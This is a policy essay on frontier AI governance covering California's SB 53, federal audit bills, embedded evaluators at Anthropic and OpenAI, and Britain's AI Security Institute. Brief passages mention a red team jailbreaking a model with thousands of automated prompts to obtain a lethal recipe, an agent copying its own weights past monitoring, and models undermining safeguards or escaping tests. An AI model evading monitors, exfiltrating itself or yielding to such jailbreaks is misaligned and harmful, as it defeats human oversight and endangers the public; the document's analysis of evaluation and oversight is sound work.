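A more serious problem is that thresholds can miss capable models from small companies. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another industry group made this argument against SB 53, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of the company's size. The governor's expert working group similarly warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could overlook important developers and catch large firms that were only exploring AI.

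SB 53 avoids the second error, since a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a frontier model. It is more prone to the first, because the main duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. Anthropic, which supported the bill, replied that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. That is reasonable while frontier training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so as better methods lower the cost. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

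New York's original bill partly solved this problem. It also covered developers that spent at least $5 million on distillation, which transfers the abilities of a frontier model to a smaller one, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended definition depends on computing power alone. A cheaper fix would be to extend only the penalties for unreported incidents to all frontier developers. A mid-sized company would then pay almost nothing unless it had an incident to report.

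Thresholds also go out of date. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a forecast that about 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays the same, the law will gradually cover models well behind the frontier. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to change the definitions.

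That protects the thresholds from an agency under pressure from industry, but it also makes them slow to change. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, and that an urgency bill needs a two-thirds vote. Thresholds based on measured capability would cover cheap but capable models and would not need constant revision. But SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, and capability can't be tested until training is well under way.

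### California's plans to go further

The Hugging Face breach led Newsom to reconsider some of what he had vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluators, verified safety frameworks, a shutdown mechanism and wider incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting proposals, which go further. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

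State standards would stop companies from writing their own obligations. But the proposals call for baseline standards for all AI companies, which could end the start-up's current exemption. The burden on the start-up would depend largely on whether legislators kept the revenue and computing thresholds for costly requirements such as independent testing. The state would also need far more expertise than two temporary advisers provide, because an official who orders a shutdown has to know within hours whether a model is dangerous. The proposals are recommendations and don't change any company's duties unless the legislature acts.

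### Washington's attempt to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Moses, the Justice Department set up a task force to fight such laws in court, and its targets include California's. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told a conference it was "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules and also forbid states from making any, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

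Federal pre-emption of a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Democrats are about to control Congress and mostly oppose the draft Great American AI Act, so a broad override looks unlikely unless it comes with federal rules they consider strong enough.

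Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds annual independent audits and is also due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI endorsed it and said the three states were beginning to create a de facto national framework. Once companies have built compliance systems around these laws, they have less to gain from overturning them.

Uncertainty can still make a state hesitate to hire. A legislature may not want to fund permanent posts for a law that a court could suspend next year, and a specialist may not leave a well-paid job to take one. New York's fees would not remove this risk, because the income would probably disappear if the law did. California may have chosen temporary advisers for this reason, or because CCST, which has placed scientists in state government for 17 years, was the quickest way to find experts. New York appointed Gilman and opened its registration portal after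 Trump's order, which suggests that the threat has not stopped it.

States can reduce the risk by hiring people who would be useful under other laws. New York's AI enforcement unit, for example, could also work on the state's chatbot rules. SB 53 also offers some protection. Cal OES can let developers follow an equally strict federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but a developer that chose to do so and then broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53. California would therefore still need people who understand incident reports.

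## Private auditors and evaluators

The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times what CAISI received for 2026, although METR's money may arrive over several years. California, meanwhile, relied on two temporary advisers to help apply SB 53. A government that cannot hire enough experts could pay private organisations to check AI developers, as the EU's AI Office can for model tests, or it could make developers pay for the checks.

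### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a system of compulsory private regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. Each company would have to buy the services of one regulator but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed requirements, check compliance and develop their own tools, such as monitoring hardware. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government could also authorise the private regulators to collect fines.

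Suppose a government decides that delivery drones may injure at most one person per million flights. One private regulator might inspect the drones' software, while another might fit each drone with a device that grounds it when it behaves oddly. Drone companies would pick whichever regulator was cheaper or more convenient, and the government would only have to count injuries. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would not compete on safety, because each could keep its licence only by showing that it achieved the required outcomes.

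This works less well for rare disasters. If one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 2% chance, their chances of getting through five years without one are about 95% and 90%. A government that saw no disasters in either group would have learned almost nothing about which was safer. For frontier models it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the same kind of engineers that it struggles to hire. It would need fewer of them than if it did all the testing itself, but it would still need some.

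*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea and suggests that AI agents will let small teams do much more. That could help small auditors compete with large ones, but the best agents come from the companies these auditors would audit.

### Voluntary certification in California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary version of this idea for AI developers. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify that a developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level. An early version had the attorney general issue the licenses, and later amendments gave that job to a new commission. A certified developer would have gained some legal protection if someone injured by its model sued.

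Under the bill, a developer would choose and pay its own certifier. Each certifier would need state approval for a plan describing how it would test models and what it would require of developers. A developer that ignored a certifier's advice could lose its certificate and the legal protection that came with it, but could still sell the model. Because that protection was the main reason to pay for a certificate, developers would have had an incentive to look for a lenient certifier. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

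### Compulsory assessment in the federal bills

Under the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a private auditor, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director of CAISI would license these auditors, called independent verification organisations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year. The sponsors favour private auditors as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

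In July the sponsors moved a much-changed version of the scheme into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would issue the licences. The bill would require a licensed auditor only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

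Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need only a yearly audit by an unlicensed third party. That audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a licensed auditor also judges whether the framework is good enough. The spending test also covers heavily funded developers with little revenue, which can be exempt from the main duties in California and New York.

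A licensed auditor could demand the unredacted records and access to systems and staff that it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, such as confidentiality terms, but the auditor's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. A company that hoped to save $50 million by hiding its test records would risk losing more than that after 50 days.

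The bill is weaker when a developer ignores an auditor's advice. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent that copied its own weights, and recommends a fix. The auditor must send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which limits the developer's chance to bargain over the wording. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The under secretary receives the auditor's opinion, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

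A developer that misses a deadline or misrepresents the facts could face the daily fine. But one that openly said it would do nothing might not break the law, because it only has to describe its actions. The under secretary could perhaps close this loophole by regulating when a repair is compulsory. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act on known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

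These auditors would have less power than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, which could impose requirements themselves. The standard they apply is also vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Two honest auditors could disagree if only one expected the model to speed up medical research, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

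OpenAI backed the plan for compulsory audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill does not appear to have passed the House by early December.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

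Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in late 2026, though no law required it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to follow. Both companies also signed the September White House agreement, which covers independent evaluation. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares two evaluation organisations' arrangements, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

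| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI must approve staff or join the process |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent reports, with limits on using staff conversations |
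| Company redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for findings |

METR has more freedom. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team has desks at Anthropic and cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged messages and usually details of model architecture, which it fears could leak because the evaluators may also work for its rivals. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

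METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluation. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

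OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, as its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes. The new agreements go further but still set a specific task for each evaluator. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, whether demanding tests can make them do so, whether they have done so inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help find faults during training.

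OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to freely, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence for the finding and ask evaluators to delay publication.

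Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say these terms fall short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. This access matters because an evaluator who checks only agreed claims can easily miss a problem that nobody thought to include. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

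Even METR's access has practical limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people with this access could still investigate a few serious questions well. The larger weakness is that no law requires either company to renew its arrangement after an embarrassing report.

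Legal pressure could also make companies more cautious, since a developer facing lawsuits has more reason to worry about what an evaluator will publish. California sued OpenAI the week of its announcement, and ITPro reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, as evidence of a "loss of control".

### Can small organisations live on audits?

If audits were compulsory, safety organisations would have paying customers. In a hypothetical case, five developers that each needed 20 full-time auditors, at $400,000 a year per person including overheads, would spend $40 million a year in total. Even part of that sum would matter to groups that now depend largely on philanthropy. Illinois may be the first to create this demand when its audit law takes effect.

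Voluntary arrangements are a less dependable source of income. Anthropic says its evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. This protects their independence but favours organisations that already have other funding. If necessary, METR can use its own funds to pay six people to work at Anthropic, whereas a new group with no donors probably could not.

A licence would also be expensive to obtain. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant would have to submit its tests and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, prove its staff's qualifications and show that it was independent of the AI industry. If the application cost $1 million, it would take a third of a small group's $3 million budget but 0.01% of a consultancy's $10 billion revenue. Large consultancies are already interested, and Accenture is among Anthropic's outside partners.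 The independence test could also exclude small firms that sell safety tools to AI developers.

Security adds to the cost. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for accessing public models, and they later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor with access to unreleased models would be a more valuable target, so a newcomer would need strong security before signing its first contract.

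The bill would help newcomers in two ways. A licensed auditor could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist group. The group would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but apparently would not need its own licence. Licensed auditors would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Without that protection, a non-profit with $10 million could face claims for billions and would probably struggle to find an insurer.

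Legal immunity weakens an auditor's reason to be careful. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that merely did poor work could lose its licence and reputation but would not owe damages. A compromise would be to cap liability at several times the audit fee, so that small auditors could buy insurance but would still pay something for carelessness.

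The timing of the audit duty could also limit competition. Very large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the first licence being granted to an organisation that can take on a client. If only one or two organisations had licences by then, they could charge high prices and would have little reason to improve. Under the bill, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on barriers to entry, but nobody would be required to remove them.

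### When the client pays the auditor

An auditor that its client chooses and pays has a financial reason to go easy on that client. Suppose an auditor earns $8 million a year from each of three developers, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points. That report would cost the auditor $2.4 million on average in the next year. If a lenient report carried a 5% chance of the auditor losing its licence, and with it all $24 million in yearly fees, the lenient report would cost only $1.2 million on average. The government would have to raise that chance above 10% to make the lenient report more expensive than the honest one.

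*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a way to remove this conflict. The Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories since 1996 to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, the economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

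In the reformed system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced largely false reports. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, fine particles in the air, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully only in the reformed one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

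Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions between factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate information about their emissions.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt their reports. It is less clear which part of the reform did most to prevent this, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The lesson also applies imperfectly to AI, because a judgement about whether a model's safeguards are adequate is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which a second inspector can measure again. AI evaluators that depend on donors may also value their reputation for honesty more than any one contract.

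Under the U.S. House bill, the under secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements. The bill also gives auditors a reason to report problems. If a client's safeguards fail, an auditor can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer ignored. But the developer would still choose its auditor and pay it directly. Germer (2026) raises a related objection in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

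Congress could adopt the rest of the Gujarat reform by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning auditors from a central pool. Purely random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, and a new team might need months to understand a company's systems. The under secretary could instead draw from the auditors qualified for each kind of risk and assign them for three years at a time. This would also help newcomers, because a licensed auditor with no contacts among developers would have the same chance of work as an established one.

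## Britain's AI Security Institute as tester and funder

Britain employs its own evaluators instead of licensing private ones. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and gives grants to outside researchers. No law requires developers to show it unreleased models or fix the faults it finds. Its legal position is therefore much like CAISI's, but it has far more money.

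### How AISI hired 250 people

AISI started with £100 million, while the EU's AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer cites. By August 2025 AISI employed about 250 people, some 90 of them technical. Its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, but AISI does not appear to have published a newer figure for its total staff.

AISI has grown partly because it pays more than the AI Office and has more open nationality rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. At least two of the Office's employees moved to AISI in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz, a safety specialist, moved from AISI to the Office.

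The government also freed AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this let the institute work like a start-up inside government. Recruits get access to unreleased models and priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which few universities could offer.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute suggested another explanation, that many people at AISI can concentrate on advanced models without having to apply any law. The AI Office needs lawyers, case handlers and policy staff as well as engineers. AISI's 250 employees would therefore not be enough to replace the AI Office, even though AISI's technical staff outnumber the 72 people in the Office's two enforcement teams.

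The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team works. When one model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. A regulator that relied on a developer's description of its safeguards would probably have missed both failures.

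AISI also publishes many of its testing tools, including a software package called Inspect, for anyone to use. Small developers and evaluators can adapt a tested tool instead of paying engineers to build one.

### A flat budget, then £120 million more

AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, a total of £240 million over four years, to "maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut in cash terms. With inflation at 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than AISI had that year. DSIT describes its figures as a guide and can move money between years, but the plan left little room for growth while models were becoming more capable and harder to test.

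The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. It gave no period for this money but specified three years for a different body, the AI Economics Institute, so three years is a reasonable guess for AISI too. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, the £120 million would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to £100 million.

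How long AISI has to spend the money affects whether it should hire. With £40 million a year, it could offer engineers jobs until 2030. If it had to spend the whole sum in one year, it would do better to buy computing time and outside contracts, because it could not keep paying new staff once its budget fell back to £60 million.

AISI's budget is sometimes put at six times CAISI's and sometimes at eight, and both can be right because each institute has two budget figures. At $1.34 to the pound, AISI's earlier budget of £66 million is about $88 million, or six times the $15 million that CAISI could spend in 2026 with its modernisation loan. AISI's newer budget of £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's regular appropriation of $10 million. Six is the better figure for comparing what the two could spend in the same year, though it falls to a little over five with AISI's newer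 budget.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the US government's AI Action Plan. Britain already spends almost exactly that much on AISI. The two institutes have different tasks, but the estimate suggests that AISI's budget is about right for a serious testing programme.

### Access that another government can stop

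A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. AISI had no right to see the next version, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, although similar American bodies had it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had received the model.

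Three weeks later the problem affected a second developer. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

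An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, which is hard to reconcile with the policy unless American testers had finished with Astra first. The policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

AISI could still have tested the public models after their launch, as any customer could, but it would have lost the chance to report a fault before millions of people had access. Mythos 5.1 would have been harder to test because Anthropic gave it only to approved partners.

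Access returned within weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and that he credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

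During those weeks AISI had the same staff, computers and budget as before, but it had no legal right to access the models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

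A British testing law would have helped somewhat in September. If Anthropic could not sell Opus 5.5 in Britain until AISI had tested it, the company would have had a commercial reason to resist the White House's request or to delay the British launch. But Washington could have replaced its request with an export control, as it did in June. Anthropic would then have had to obey American law and stay out of the British market. The EU's AI Office, which has a legal right to evaluate models, would face the same problem, although more companies would hesitate to give up such a large market.

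The British government had shown little interest in such a law. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether it would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a model that escapes during its developer's own tests, when no hospital, bank or other regulated user is involved.

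Ministers have since taken limited steps. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government will amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. It is not yet clear which companies would have to report or whether AISI would gain any power of its own.

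### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI has more control over its grants. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Universities, non-profits and firms in any country could apply.

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. AISI then judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team. It planned to finish this first sift in one week, according to the original call, *The Alignment Project*. More than 800 applications arrived, so ten reviewers would each have had to judge at least 16 a day to finish on time. At that pace, a familiar name or university could easily have counted for more than it should, although AISI may have taken longer than planned.

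The next stage was friendlier to newcomers because each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for four weeks to improve the plan and budget. First-time applicants for public money often have a good idea but do not know how officials expect it to be presented, and a sponsor can help with that. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, after new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million. About 7.5% of applicants received a grant. Only one in eight passed the first sift, while 59% of those shortlisted were funded.

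The average award was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects. Later contributions nearly doubled the number of winners. Without them, two-thirds of the shortlist would have received no funding.

AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025. It announced the winners on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the call opened, although some applicants may have heard earlier. A salaried professor can wait that long, but two researchers who have left their jobs to start a non-profit may run out of savings first.

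### New groups or established professors?

The winners work in 8 of the applicants' 42 countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some narrowing was inevitable with 60 grants, but a drop this large suggests that the money went mainly to places with strong research institutions.

AISI gave three projects as examples of the range of its awards. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, for example by deciding what a system may remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford lead a project on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit trying to build an AI system that is safe by design.

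Two of the three projects are led by established professors at rich American universities. The third, LawZero, is a new organisation, but its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known computer scientists in the world. None of the three is a commercial start-up or a group of unknown researchers. AISI presumably chose them as examples partly because they would impress readers, so the other 57 projects may include more newcomers. Still, these three show that awards outside the large AI companies do not always support less-established developers.

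There is also a case for funding professors. Bergemann and Morris are eminent economists but new to AI safety, and one of the programme's aims was to bring such people into the field. Without the grant, they might well have worked on other economic problems. A grant would add less if it went to a young safety group that would have done the same research anyway with a donor's money.

AISI could get a rough estimate, fairly cheaply, of how much of their research the winners would have done without a grant. It turned down 41 shortlisted projects that had passed the same sift as the winners, and it could ask those applicants two years later whether they had gone ahead anyway. The estimate would probably be somewhat low, because the rejected projects were the weakest on the shortlist and would also have found it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

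Bengio's role also raises a question of process, because he sits on AISI's advisory board and is one of the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. In a field this small, a fund that excluded every adviser's organisation would lose many good applicants. It would be enough to publish which advisers were connected to a winning project and confirm that they took no part in the decision.

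### Paid after the work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its grants slightly too late for groups without reserves. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for monthly payments in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one payment in advance.

Suppose a new non-profit wins £450,000 for an 18-month project and spends £25,000 a month. It reports at the end of the first month and is paid four weeks later. By then it has spent about £50,000, so it needs that much in the bank before it starts. A university could easily cover the gap, but a group of three people might have to borrow from a donor or work without pay. An advance of two months' costs for every organisation below a certain size would solve the problem, and AISI would risk only £50,000 on this project.

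Firms could apply, but on additional terms set by the programme's funding partners. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a notice from 2025, invited start-ups to request between $100,000 and $2 million and stated that the standard grant agreement was not negotiable. Fixed terms save a small firm the cost of hiring a lawyer to negotiate, but a firm that cannot accept one of the clauses has to withdraw.

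Winners can also receive cloud computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. Private investors may put money into start-ups whose research could become a product. This money could support a firm after its grant ends, but it does not help non-profits, and investors have little reason to fund a method that the firm must share freely.

### No second round in 2026

AISI and DSIT both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI was saying on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened by early December.

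The change is worst for small groups. More than 740 applicants failed in the first round, and some probably spent the spring improving their proposals. A university department can put a rejected idea aside for a year, while a new group may have to close. If the next programmes are for academics only, independent non-profits and firms could lose access to the funding.

The £120 million from the Budget could pay for another round, but the Treasury says the money is for testing, research and standards and does not mention grants.

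### Smaller grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded research on the resilience of systems such as hospitals, financial markets and transport as AI spreads through them. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, so the total was at most £4 million.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for research on AI security, including work on better protection against misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so it could support between 25 and 100 projects. Researchers in any country can apply, but only through a university or a non-profit.

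That condition excludes young firms. A three-person company with a new method for detecting attacks on models would have to find a university partner or look elsewhere. The government may have wanted to avoid subsidising private profits, or to keep the results open. It could have done both by accepting firms and requiring them to publish their findings. Companies have other options, since the October package included £25 million for AI and cybersecurity innovators and £60 million for a research procurement scheme that covers AI security.

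The Challenge Fund is faster than the Alignment Project. Under the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, an applicant hears the result of the first stage within two to four weeks, spends about two more on the full application and gets a decision within another four, so the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. The fund also pays in arrears, which is easier to manage on a small grant. A one-year project worth £100,000 costs about £8,000 a month, so two months' costs come to less than £17,000.

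Applicants must propose research that would not otherwise happen. This requirement is sensible, but every applicant has a reason to claim that its project meets it. Reviewers would have more evidence if they asked what other funding a group has applied for and what it would do if AISI rejected its application.

### Company money in a public fund

The companies that AISI tests also help pay for its grants. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), 21% of the project's total funding and nearly half of the £12 million added that month. That is enough to pay for about 12 projects at the average award.

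Joint funding partly solves the public-good problem, because each company gets more research for its money when others contribute too. The research also takes place outside the companies, so no single company can easily withhold an unwelcome result.

A funder could steer money away from research that might embarrass it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's contribution does not influence the selection process and only pays for more projects that AISI had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant. The timing supports OpenAI's account. Applications closed five months before the company announced its contribution, so it had little opportunity to shape the call or discourage anyone from applying.

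Anthropic and Amazon do not have that defence, because they were already partners when AISI published the call. The funding partners also had a say in the additional terms for firms, and some of those firms could become their competitors or suppliers. The terms may have been fair, but a small firm has reason to ask who wrote them. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing one set of conditions for all commercial applicants.

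The award to LawZero is some evidence that company money has not narrowed the research. LawZero's design is an alternative to the general-purpose agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and a fund that served those companies' interests would have had reason to reject it. OpenAI also wrote that it wanted to support ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale.

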